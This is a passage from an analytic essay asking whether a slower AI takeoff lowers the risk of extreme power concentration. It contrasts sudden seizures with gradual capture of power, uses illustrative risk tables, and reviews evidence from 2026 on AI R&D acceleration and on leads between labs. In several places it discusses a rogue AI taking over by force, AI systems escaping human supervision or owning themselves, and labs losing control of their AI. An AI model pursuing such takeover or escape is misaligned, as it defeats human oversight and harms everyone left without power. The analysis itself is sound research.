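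If the sceptics are right, the offset ratio is close to zero. In the first example, the chance of gradual capture was 5% in the fast world and 20% in the slow one. If a slower takeoff did nothing to encourage gradual capture, the total risk would be 30% in the fast world and about 11% in the slow one. The offset ratio would then be about 7%, all of it from pre-emption.

### How hard it is to seize power by force

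In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) is also sceptical about sudden takeovers, arguing that a rogue AI would find it much harder to overthrow a government by force than many AI safety researchers suppose. It would have to capture the military's weapons, build its own or persuade the armed forces not to fight. The United States has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and most of its military equipment is physically guarded, operated by people and disconnected from the internet. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for roughly $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment. He says AI agents with total control of the internet and the power grid could have disabled virtually none of it.

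He accepts that no single obstacle is insurmountable, but argues that a takeover requires many unlikely things to happen together. This is a strong objection to any one detailed story. If a plan has five independent steps and each has an even chance of working, the plan succeeds about 3% of the time. The objection is weaker against takeovers in general, because four separate plans like that would give about a 12% chance that at least one works. The steps probably aren't independent either, since an AI that can overcome one obstacle is more likely to overcome the next.

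Steckler is writing about AI that acts on its own. His argument also suggests that coups led by people are less likely, but it applies more to a company's coup than to an official's. A chief executive who tried to hack the army's weapons or build a private force would face most of the same obstacles as the AI. A president or a general, however, already has authority over the troops and access to the bases. On Singh's account of coups, he would only have to convince the two million soldiers that the others had accepted him, without having to defeat them.

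It is also a problem for the view that slower is safer, because if sudden seizures are unlikely at any speed, a slower takeoff has less risk to remove. The table below adapts the first illustrative example to allow for pre-emption. The sudden risk is either the same as before (25% in the fast world and 5% in the slow one) or half that in both worlds.

| Sudden risk | Does slower takeoff encourage gradual capture? | Total, fast world | Total, slow world |
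|---|---|---|---|
| As before | Yes | 30% | 25% |
| As before | No | 30% | 11% |
| Halved | Yes | 18% | 23% |
| Halved | No | 18% | 9% |

If a slower takeoff encourages gradual capture, halving the sudden risk means that slowing down raises the total risk by 5 points instead of lowering it by 5. If a slower takeoff doesn't encourage gradual capture, slowing down still lowers the total risk, but by 9 points instead of 19. Someone who finds Steckler convincing about force therefore has a good reason to favour a slower takeoff only if they are also sceptical about gradual capture.

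Steckler expects the physical obstacles to take a long time to clear, and thinks the world will become more alert to AI risks in the meantime. He thinks a total war with a rival such as China would reduce most but not all of the barriers to military AI. For example, mass-producing autonomous drones would require alternatives to Chinese components, and these alternatives don't yet exist. A slower takeoff would allow time to develop them and rebuild the army around the drones, so it could raise the risk of a coup by robot soldiers while lowering the risk that one project gains a decisive lead.

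### The risks that remain

The case for slowing down shows that the risk from the sudden route falls, but not that the risk from the other routes stays the same, which is its main weakness. Rivals that catch up with the leading AI company may prevent it from dominating them, but they don't help a worker whom any of their products can replace.

The Forethought researchers themselves describe dangers that require neither a large technological lead nor a robot army. A head of state could replace civil servants, who can refuse or leak orders, with AI systems that do neither. Governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use, and cheap AI labour would let a leader use those powers selectively against opponents. A government that raised most of its revenue by taxing AI companies would also have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous, much as some oil-rich states neglect theirs.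 These dangers all depend on how widely governments and companies use AI, and a slower takeoff gives them more years to adopt it before anyone has a decisive lead.

The benefits of trustworthy AI for institutions depend on which institutions get it. A ministry could use the same system to uncover a plot or to monitor the opposition. If the executive adopts AI years before the legislature and the courts do, the extra time from a slower takeoff could weaken the checks on executive power.

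Doubt that power could be captured gradually would fill this gap, but the evidence for that doubt comes from a period in which AI mostly assists people instead of replacing them. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt AI will cause a catastrophe expect no takeoff, only a modest boost to research. With that expectation, they have good reason to think power will stay distributed, since most people would still be needed at work. But a slow takeoff, as she describes it, still leads from automated science to an unrecognisable world within years. Today's sluggish adoption of AI is weak evidence about how much leverage ordinary people would have then.

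## The view that gradual capture makes up the difference

The case against relying on a slower takeoff starts with ordinary people losing their leverage. Once AI can do their work, the powerful no longer have to offer them anything in return, whether the change takes months or decades.

This is a good reason to expect some danger of gradual capture in a slow takeoff. But if that danger is no greater than in a fast takeoff, it offsets little of the fall in risk from fast routes, beyond the small amount due to pre-emption. Gradual capture can make up the difference only if at least some of its causes work better with more time.

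### Labour as leverage

In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar called labour a valuable good that nobody can seize. A government can imprison workers, but it can't take their labour and sell it, so workers can bargain by withholding it, at the extreme through a general strike. She expects AI to eventually automate most or all human work, and she sees the resulting loss of leverage as the main reason to think power could become very concentrated.

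*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how most people could lose their influence over what the economy produces. They have that influence because they have money to spend, and they have money because they do useful work. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to others. If AI did nearly all cognitive work better than people, there would be few tasks left to move to, and most income would go to whoever owned the AI.

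On this view, automation is the main cause of concentration, and a decisive lead only adds to it. A few people own most capital, whereas nearly everyone can work, so a shift of income from labour to capital concentrates economic power even if many companies compete to supply the AI. Competition might move the profits from AI developers to chip makers, or to the businesses that use AI, but capital owners would still receive them. Similarly, soldiers and officials lose leverage when governments can replace them with AI. A project that pulls far ahead of its rivals gains additional power, but automation could still concentrate power if several companies or countries remained rivals.

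The argument shows that some risk of power concentration would remain even if no one gained a decisive lead. Taken at face value, it also implies that a slower takeoff would reduce the total risk, because it treats a fast takeoff as amplifying gradual capture. It gives no reason to think the risk from gradual capture would rise as the risk from a fast takeoff fell.

Extra time might even help workers for a while. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow during the early stages of automation and collapse shortly before AI can do everything. Hadshar also thinks human labour could become more valuable before it becomes less valuable, because manual work is hard to automate. A slower takeoff would probably make this period longer.

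However, high wages are an imperfect sign of leverage. According to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), an economics paper, the labour share of income that maximises wages depends only on the amount of capital per worker, in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale (where doubling all inputs doubles output). A technology that lowers labour's share can therefore raise wages. Workers who together earned 20% of national income might each be richer than workers who earned 60% of a smaller national income, but a general strike would threaten less of the economy if AI could do their work.

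One part of the labour argument does take time. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills that AI looks likely to replace, which makes replacement more attractive when it becomes possible. This would happen over years of schooling and hiring. In a fast takeoff, AI would replace workers before their skills declined, so the two routes differ mostly in timing.

### States that can do without their citizens

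Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and have depended on most people obeying the law without being forced to. Kulveit and colleagues draw on historical work suggesting that this dependence encouraged states to provide schools and extend political rights, because they wanted skilled workers and motivated armies. If AI companies supplied most tax revenue and AI systems did most police and military work, a government would lose much less by ignoring its people.

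The usual comparison is with rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources instead of taxing their citizens' work. By Hadshar's rough figures, oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Of these, only Norway is a healthy democracy. It may have remained one because its democratic institutions were already strong when the oil money arrived, in which case other established democracies might cope with AI revenue too. Or it may have remained one because 30% is a fairly small share. Hadshar expects practically all government revenue to come from AI eventually, so if the second explanation is right, even established democracies would be at risk. We can't tell from these cases which explanation is right, because Norway had both stronger institutions and a smaller share of revenue from oil.

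*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a "token tax" on AI, makes the same comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The Gulf is a more useful example when described correctly, because it shows that a state can keep its citizens fairly comfortable while giving them very little say. A government that doesn't need its people may still find it cheap to keep them content.

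Redistribution solves only part of the problem. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if people live on state payments funded by AI, they lose economic leverage over the state and the state gains it over them. If the payments stop and there are no jobs, people can't support themselves by going back to work.

A government comes to depend on AI revenue as AI takes over the economy, which could happen after a ten-month takeoff as well as a ten-year one. If Norway's early institutions saved it, extra time should help, because other countries could prepare before most of the money arrives. The token tax proposal calls for governments to pass the tax before they lose all incentive to do so, and a slower takeoff would give them more time.

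### Capture without a coup

Today even a billionaire has trouble turning money into work, because people have particular skills and refuse some jobs, organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size, and raising more workers takes decades. Hadshar expects AI to loosen all these limits, because an owner could pay to run more copies of a system, at least until computing power ran short. Wealth would buy influence more easily than it does now, and the owner could use that influence to become wealthier.

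A slower takeoff gives this cycle more time, but it also slows down each round. Suppose a group's wealth grows by 10% a year relative to everyone else's. After twenty years, its relative wealth will be 6.7 times what it was at the start. If everything happened ten times as fast, the same gain would take two years. A fast takeoff even makes the most extreme version more likely. Hadshar describes a company or country "outgrowing the world" until it accounts for 99% of all production, and thinks this would depend on quite a big intelligence explosion.

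Political influence is different, because elections and legislation still happen on a human timetable. Hadshar doesn't expect the United States to take away anyone's vote. In the future she describes, small groups within the parties still choose the candidates, but they increasingly rely on big technology companies' AI systems, which favour candidates who approve of those companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidate who offers the best state handouts wins. Voters accept this because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people believe about issues such as whether AI systems deserve rights.

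*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper about liability for AI agents, replies that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They probably will keep these powers formally, but Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely more and more on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. An oversight board could keep all its legal powers but be unable to understand what the AI systems it oversees are doing. Voting protects people only if they can tell which candidates would defend their interests and those candidates can change things once elected.

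Extra time seems more likely to strengthen this mechanism than any of the others. Parties have to hand over the selection of candidates, voters have to get used to living on handouts, and companies have to become the main source of information, all of which could take several elections. Hadshar thinks the erosion of public understanding may matter more in slower worlds, because in fast ones there isn't enough time for anyone to gain much power that way. She also agreed with Qureshi's suggestion that values could wear away slowly. Respect for equal political rights might survive the first years of automation out of habit, but a generation later, leaders who had never needed ordinary people's work might wonder why they should keep sharing power with them.

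### Feedback between economy, culture and state

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state could each stop serving people, and that a failure in one would help cause failures in the others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising to get weaker rules, which let it replace more workers. They cite the tobacco industry, which spent money for decades to influence government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

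They also warn that using one system to correct another can move the problem from one to the other. If a government regulates AI-made entertainment and news to protect the public, it gains power over what citizens hear about the government. If a country gives voters more direct control over the state, the state becomes more exposed to whatever shapes voters' opinions.

Feedback like this takes time. A tobacco-style campaign wouldn't fit into an eight-month takeoff, so a slower takeoff could plausibly make the whole process more likely. But extra years would also give corrective feedback more time. States restrain companies, voters remove governments, and these systems start out serving people fairly well. Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only the feedback that makes things worse.

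Competition is a more plausible reason for the two routes to substitute for each other. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose business to companies that let AI decide, and states that rely on people to fall behind states that don't. This pressure is greatest when rivals are close together, and a slower takeoff tends to keep them close. A leader with no serious rival could keep people involved in its decisions, although it might not want to. Close competition could therefore both prevent a decisive lead and push everyone to hand more decisions to AI. It would then be a parameter shared by both routes, and a large offset ratio needs a shared parameter of this kind.

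It is unclear how strong the pressure would be. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on the paper, Tom Davidson argues that cooperation shouldn't be too hard because only a few states and companies lead in AI, governments can regulate companies, and trustworthy AI could help negotiate agreements. But the current race between AI companies suggests that having few competitors is not enough by itself to produce cooperation.

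Some of the other mechanisms in *Gradual Disempowerment* would get worse in a faster takeoff. Regulators would fall further behind, and people would have less time to develop what the paper calls cultural "antibodies", meaning learned caution about threats such as deepfakes and very persuasive bots. Kulveit and colleagues argue that "even an incremental increase in AI capabilities" poses a substantial risk, so the danger remains when progress is slow, but despite the paper's title, they don't argue that slow progress is worse.

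### Whether a fast takeoff only compresses the process

Gradual capture might also happen in fast takeoffs, over fewer years. In the 80,000 Hours story about Apex AI, it takes six. If fast takeoffs usually lead to gradual capture when nobody stages a coup, gradual capture is a greater danger than it seems, but slowing down is also more useful. A slower takeoff would still remove the risk of a sudden seizure of power, and it would add very little risk of gradual capture, because most of that risk already exists in a fast takeoff.

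The table below shows this with the first illustrative example, in which a slower takeoff cuts the sudden risk from 25% to 5%. In the slow world, the chance of gradual capture if nobody seizes power first is always 21%. Only the corresponding chance in the fast world varies.

| Chance of gradual capture in the fast world, if nobody seizes power first | Total, fast world | Total, slow world | Offset ratio |
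|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (little compression) | 30% | 25% | 75% |
| 14% (partial compression) | 36% | 25% | 48% |
| 21% (full compression) | 41% | 25% | 21% |

So someone who believes that gradual capture is coming at any takeoff speed should expect slowing down to cut the total by 16 points, while someone who believes that it needs a slow takeoff should expect a cut of only 5. The beliefs sound alike, and both can make a person pessimistic about slow takeoffs, but the first gives a much stronger reason to want one.

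Some compression seems likely because a fast takeoff leaves more time afterwards for gradual capture. Suppose AI reaches human level at AI research in 2030. By 2060, a world with a one-year takeoff would have had 29 years of vastly superhuman AI, and a world with a twenty-year takeoff would have had ten. If people lose their influence during the years when nobody needs their work, the fast world would probably have had more of those years. The new generation of leaders who never needed the public would also come of age sooner in the fast world.

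A fast takeoff leaves less room for gradual capture only if something ends that danger early. A sudden seizure of power would do so, but such pre-emption accounts for only a small part of a large offset. A takeover by AI systems would also end it, so a slowdown that prevented one would leave more worlds in which people could still capture power from each other. More hopefully, societies might use very advanced AI to build new safeguards soon after a fast takeoff, before anyone had gradually gained control. The case for near-complete substitution depends heavily on possibilities like these, which nobody has worked out in detail.

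Hadshar thinks the scenarios differ in how much they depend on rapid AI progress. A company that secretly builds a robot army would need a very large intelligence explosion, but a head of state who makes the army's AI personally loyal would not, and could succeed even with several competing AI suppliers. Many of the economic scenarios would come late, possibly after quite a gradual period. But if change continued at business-as-usual speed, she would expect institutions to respond in time, though she doesn't find that speed plausible.

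If she is right about institutions, the risk of gradual capture is highest at some middle takeoff speed, too fast for institutions to keep up with but too slow for anyone to seize power first. Slowing a takeoff from months to a few years could then replace much of the risk of a fast seizure with the risk of gradual capture, while slowing it much further could reduce both.

### Too many rulers, or none

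The main objection to treating gradual capture as a full substitute for sudden seizure is that it may not produce extreme concentration. Davidson accepts that states could lose their incentive to serve citizens, and that power could pass to a relatively small number of capital owners, executives and officials. If the largest shareholders are included, this group could number in the hundreds or thousands, far above the usual limit of 20 or 25 people for extreme concentration. Davidson thinks AI-enabled coups would concentrate power more extremely and are more concerning for that reason.

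Kulveit and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that nobody would be in charge. AI systems might do so much work so quickly that no person could supervise it, and some might in effect own themselves. Most economic activity could eventually serve purposes that no human chose. That would be a catastrophe for the supposed oligarchs too, and it wouldn't count as extreme power concentration.

Davidson doubts that this would happen if AI reliably did what its owners wanted. People would no longer earn wages, but some would still own capital, which AI could invest for them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages. The heads of leading states and companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control. He guesses that every human losing power, even though developers have made AI do what people intend, is about a tenth as likely as extreme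 power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

His argument assumes that formal owners will keep real control, which they don't always do. The British government collects taxes in the King's name, but the King has no say in how it spends them. English kings did notice they were losing their powers, though, and Charles I fought a civil war over his before he was defeated and executed. People who run superpowers and AI companies would presumably also resist if they saw what was happening, and they would be better placed to see it than almost anyone else.

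The offset ratio depends on how many people end up holding power. In the first illustrative example, a slower takeoff removed 20 points of sudden risk and added 15 points of gradual risk. If only a third of gradual captures ended with a group small enough to count as power concentration, the slower takeoff would add 5 points instead, and the ratio would fall from 75% to 25%.

The fraction of gradual capture that counts as power concentration may be especially low in slow takeoffs. Competition is one of the more plausible reasons why extra time would make gradual capture more likely, but it also keeps several groups in power. Davidson's attempt at the most convincing story in which everyone loses power includes about 20 leading AI companies and several rival geopolitical blocs. A slow takeoff is supposed to produce roughly that world, and the story ends with no human in control rather than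 a handful.

### Whether a broad oligarchy would narrow

But a group of several hundred could shrink later. 80,000 Hours suggests that economic forces might first give one country or company more political power than everyone else combined, and that a power grab inside it could then leave a handful of people in control. Executives could also replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them, or one faction could defeat the others. In the Apex story, the merged company controls 60% of the computing power used for American AI.

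Wealth has already become more concentrated among the richest billionaires. *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide* (Gioino, 2026) reports that billionaires hold a record $15.1 trillion, and that 29 "superbillionaires" have more than a quarter of it, up from 7% in 2017. This shows that wealth within a small elite can become much more unequal within a decade, but it is weak evidence about political control. The 29 don't act as a group, much of their wealth depends on share prices, and some of the increase may come from more people qualifying as superbillionaires. Their combined fortune of about $4 trillion is also only around an eighth of one year's US economic output.

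The members of an oligarchy would have strong reasons to stop it from narrowing, since most of them would lose their place. Hadshar gives several reasons why today's elites might fail to defend themselves. It may be hard to find out who has the best models or the most computing power, wars and unemployment may distract them, and returns on capital could be so high that the most powerful can buy off everyone else. These reasons are fairly convincing when applied to a wealthy person with no connection to AI, but less so for the last few hundred oligarchs, who would own the best models and have good reason to watch each other closely.

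If narrowing is likely, more of the broad captures in a slow takeoff eventually count as extreme concentration, and the offset ratio rises again. But broad oligarchies that form after a fast takeoff would be likely to narrow too, so narrowing increases substitution only to the extent that slow takeoffs produce more of these oligarchies. The last step of narrowing might well be a coup. A forecast that classifies cases by how they end would then count this as a sudden seizure, even though gradual capture had made it possible.

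An oligarchy might also never narrow. Hadshar suggests that AI could eventually enforce agreements forever, which would let several powers permanently divide resources between them. A few hundred people could then rule permanently without meeting a limit of 20, and nobody outside the agreement would be able to change it.

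## Whether a slower takeoff prevents a decisive lead

People who disagree about gradual capture mostly agree that a slow takeoff makes a decisive lead unlikely, because rivals would have more time to catch up. But how big a lead a project needs depends on how fast technology is advancing, and a slow takeoff could still be extremely fast by historical standards. If one project could gain a decisive lead even in a takeoff lasting several years, slowing down would reduce the risk of a sudden concentration of power by less than both sides assume.

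### Why a short lead might be enough

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's expectation that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30% chance that one project would gain the ability to take over the world. The Industrial Revolution took about a century, so his range covers takeoffs of about one to ten years, and only the longer ones are slow in the sense of lasting many years.

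Kokotajlo begins with the claim that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910. No country conquered the world, because none was ever 30 years ahead of its strongest rivals. Kokotajlo says he is no historian, but he is fairly confident about this.

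He then scales the 30 years down. If progress is 10 times faster, a lead of three years should be enough, and if it is 100 times faster, 0.3 years, or less than four months. The underlying relation is:

effective lead = calendar lead × speed of progress

A six-month calendar lead means that a rival will take six months to reach the leader's present position. If progress runs at twice the normal pace, that lead equals only one year of normal progress. For it to equal 30 years, progress would have to run at 60 times the normal pace.

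Kokotajlo argued that a single project could gain a decisive lead without out-inventing the rest of the world. In his model, every project can use all public discoveries plus its own secrets, so the project with the most secrets is ahead even if the others together make far more discoveries. Secrets do leak. Britain tried to keep its technology secret during the Industrial Revolution, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints. He expected an AI company to leak much less than an entire economy, and he didn't expect leaks to become 10 or 100 times more frequent because research had sped up. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. AI companies could also afford to keep their best ideas off the market for a while. DeepMind's parent company was at the time covering its losses of about a billion dollars a year.

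In his scenario, the leading project starts a year ahead and its lead shrinks to six months, which he says would by then equal 15 to 150 years of progress at normal speed. But he had assumed progress at 10 to 100 times normal speed, which would make six months equal only 5 to 50 years, so his figures require progress three times faster. The discrepancy matters most at the slow end of the range, because a lead of 5 years is far short of 30.

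### The mistake in the argument

Kokotajlo later described a more serious problem in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, if every project keeps all its discoveries secret, the leader's lead in ideas grows while its lead in time stays the same.

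Real projects also use public discoveries. Kokotajlo supposes that the leader makes 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public sources, which advance the leader and its follower equally. The gap in discoveries between them grows slightly, but the gap in time shrinks sharply, because the follower now advances much faster and reaches the leader's current level sooner.

The table below shows the two extremes for a project that starts six months ahead. In the middle column, each project speeds up only through its own discoveries, and the follower has already reached the speed shown. In the last column, all projects share their discoveries and so speed up together.

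| Speed of progress | Effective lead if the speed-up is private | Effective lead if the speed-up is shared |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 times normal | 1 year | 6 months (calendar lead of 3 months) |
| 10 times normal | 5 years | 6 months (calendar lead of 18 days) |
| 100 times normal | 50 years | 6 months (calendar lead of 2 days) |

If rivals share the speed-up, the effective lead never grows, however fast progress becomes. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. He still believes that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in a soft takeoff, and that leads of this length are fairly common in technology, but he has given up the claim that such a lead would probably last.

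Kokotajlo left several exceptions. He thinks a company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major country, unlike a company, could plausibly pull ahead and eventually win a war easily. And a company might take control of its government through technologically enhanced lobbying and activism instead of fighting it. This looks more like gradual capture than a sudden seizure, although Kokotajlo usually imagines that AI systems have already taken over the company.

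In the discussion under his review, Kokotajlo says a decisive advantage is probably more likely than in the past, because spying and leaks won't speed up as much as AI research. But he isn't sure this outweighs the automatic shrinking of leads. He also considers wide distribution of AI progress a big part of what makes a takeoff soft. If so, much of the protection against a decisive lead comes from sharing discoveries, which a slow takeoff doesn't guarantee. For example, a secret government programme could improve its AI over ten years without sharing its discoveries.

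### What extra years do to the lead

A slower takeoff gives rivals more time to copy the leader. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites evidence that advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. Extra data and computing power bring diminishing returns, and a follower with ordinary paid access to a better model can train its own on the answers, a technique called distillation. Researchers also move between companies and take their knowledge with them.

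Rivals can steal models too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means a developer can withstand a top-priority operation by a powerful state. They doubt that any company could reach level four or five within a few months. A slower takeoff gives thieves more chances but also gives the leader time to improve its security. A company that needed three years to secure its models could do so during a ten-year takeoff but not during a ten-month one.

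Secrecy is also expensive, because a project that doesn't sell its discoveries earns less, and competitors that do may outgrow it. Investors might cover its losses for a few years, as DeepMind's parent did, but in a rapidly growing economy their money would soon be small compared with the revenue of companies with products. A company is therefore less likely to hoard its discoveries for long in a slow takeoff. A government, however, could fund a secret project from taxes, which would rise with the economy.

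However, a company may be able to earn revenue and still keep its methods secret. It can sell access to a model without revealing how it built it, and competitors who distill the model recover only some of its capabilities. The company can then spend the revenue on more computing power to improve its next model. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd reports that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If two companies started with equal revenue and grew at those rates, the faster one would have about three times the other's revenue after one year and about eight times after two.

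Computing power is harder to copy than ideas. A rival that steals an AI model still needs chips to run it and to test improvements. In a simple model of AI research, Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. On that assumption, a company with equally good AI researchers and eight times the computing power would make discoveries nearly three times as fast, so its lead would grow in calendar time as well as in ideas.

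But Todd's figures also describe a smaller company, Anthropic, growing faster than OpenAI and overtaking it, even though OpenAI had more revenue to spend on chips. Kokotajlo's review lists other advantages that could plausibly lengthen a lead, such as lobbying for rules that keep competitors out, attracting the best staff and collecting data from more users. However, leading technology companies sometimes lose their position despite having all of these. It is therefore unclear whether extra years lengthen or shorten a lead, though imitation seems to shorten it more than these advantages lengthen it, as long as several well-funded companies sell similar products.

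### Whether rivals could keep pace

Many sceptics of decisive leads think one would require a sudden jump in AI ability. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligent AI would give a country a decisive military advantage only if it produced an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap. If the gains were gradual, other countries could develop their own AI and stay roughly level. Gradual gains could still be decisive if nobody interfered with the leading country, but Katzke and Futerman consider this unlikely because rivals that saw the danger early could use threats or force to halt its project.

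Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point by imagining AI progress as a series of numbered levels. Perhaps being one level ahead never gives a developer a decisive advantage, but being at level 30 when rivals are at level 15 does. A developer would then need a large lead, and reaching a level first would not be enough. This is compatible with Kokotajlo's argument, which also requires a large effective lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum disagree with him mainly about how likely anyone is to get one.

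*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes the opposing view, that automated AI research makes even a small lead impossible to close. On this view, once AI systems do the research, the project with the best systems improves fastest, so its lead can only grow. But as Kokotajlo's cars show, the gap in ability can keep growing while the follower is never more than six months behind. The leader would have to do something decisive within those six months, such as disabling its rivals' data centres. That might be possible if progress were 100 times faster than normal, but it is much harder to imagine at twice normal speed.

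Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that an intelligence explosion would make the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI, in which case no human would hold the advantage. This is a reason to doubt that racing benefits the country that wins. But the explosion would still leave ordinary people without influence.

Nuclear weapons are a bigger problem for Kokotajlo's historical argument, because most of his examples of conquest come from before 1945. A country with the weapons of 2026 probably couldn't conquer the world of 1996, because several countries already had enough nuclear weapons to make the attempt suicidal. For this reason, Katzke and Futerman make the ability to overcome nuclear deterrence a separate condition for a decisive advantage. Thirty years of normal progress might not be enough, unless it included a way to find and destroy an enemy's missiles before launch.

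These arguments are mostly about countries and are weaker when applied to struggles within one. American AI might be too weak to overcome China's nuclear deterrent but strong enough for the people who control it to dominate other Americans. Katzke and Futerman themselves expect the controllers of superintelligent AI to gain unprecedented power at home. Two rival superpowers could stay evenly matched throughout a slow takeoff while a small group took over each of them. Whether that counted as extreme concentration would depend on the total number of people in charge.

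Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a country about to fall permanently behind might sabotage its rival by attacking the rival's data centres with missiles. A slower takeoff would give the threatened country more time to notice the danger and act, which would make a decisive lead less likely but increase the risk of war.

### Leads and acceleration in late 2026

The best public models are similar in capability. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index on 28 October 2026, when only selected users had access to it. By 18 November, models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top two places. Meta is further behind. Its Muse Wonder scored 44 that month, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the leaders.

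These rankings could miss a large lead, because companies don't release some of their strongest models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Since having such models is normal among leading developers, it isn't a sign that any one of them is far ahead. But nobody has published a comparison of how far apart the internal models are.

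Including a lab's internal models can greatly change how fast its progress appears. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that, from Anthropic's public models alone, someone could argue that its progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion.) With the internal models included, progress has clearly sped up. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress in the two months before Mythos Preview. A rival moving at the normal pace would have fallen another four months behind, although a single jump can also be a lucky result that others soon match.

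The most detailed evidence of acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After examining the company's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewing about fifteen employees, METR staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), benchmark scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

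A six-month lead is worth a little less than a year of normal progress at 1.9 times normal speed, and only 18 months at three times normal speed. A project moving at twice normal speed would need a calendar lead of 15 years to be 30 years ahead, and no company has anything close to that. The effective lead in weapons is probably smaller still, because METR measured progress in AI and not in the factories that would have to build the weapons. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to more complicated real-world work.

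It is also unclear whether Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Neither explanation would mean that Anthropic is accelerating more than its competitors, but METR examined only Anthropic in this detail, so it can't rule out that possibility.

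The source of the acceleration may matter more than its present size. If the speed-up comes mainly from each company using its own unreleased models for research, it stays within that company, and leads measured in calendar time won't automatically shrink. The redactions in METR's assessment suggest that at least some of the speed-up is private. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic has commercial reasons to say this even if the information isn't very valuable, but the redactions are still an example of the hoarding Kokotajlo had in mind. Companies usually release their models eventually, though, and rivals can then learn from them.

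Outsiders may also be slow to notice a growing lead. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review in November, nearly four months later. At twice normal speed, a developer makes eight months of normal progress during a four-month delay, and at 20 times normal speed it would make more than six years of normal progress.

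Current speeds are weak evidence of how fast progress will eventually become. Cotra calculates that doubling the overall rate of progress requires researchers to work about 10 times as fast. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training, so algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so their own work must speed up by roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises the figure to about 10 because discoveries become harder as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold speed-up, which is close to this, though people often misjudge their own productivity.

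Her calculation can support either side. It suggests that limited computing power and harder problems offset most of the benefit of AI researchers, which would hold back an explosion, but also that AI already does far more of the work than a doubling implies. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

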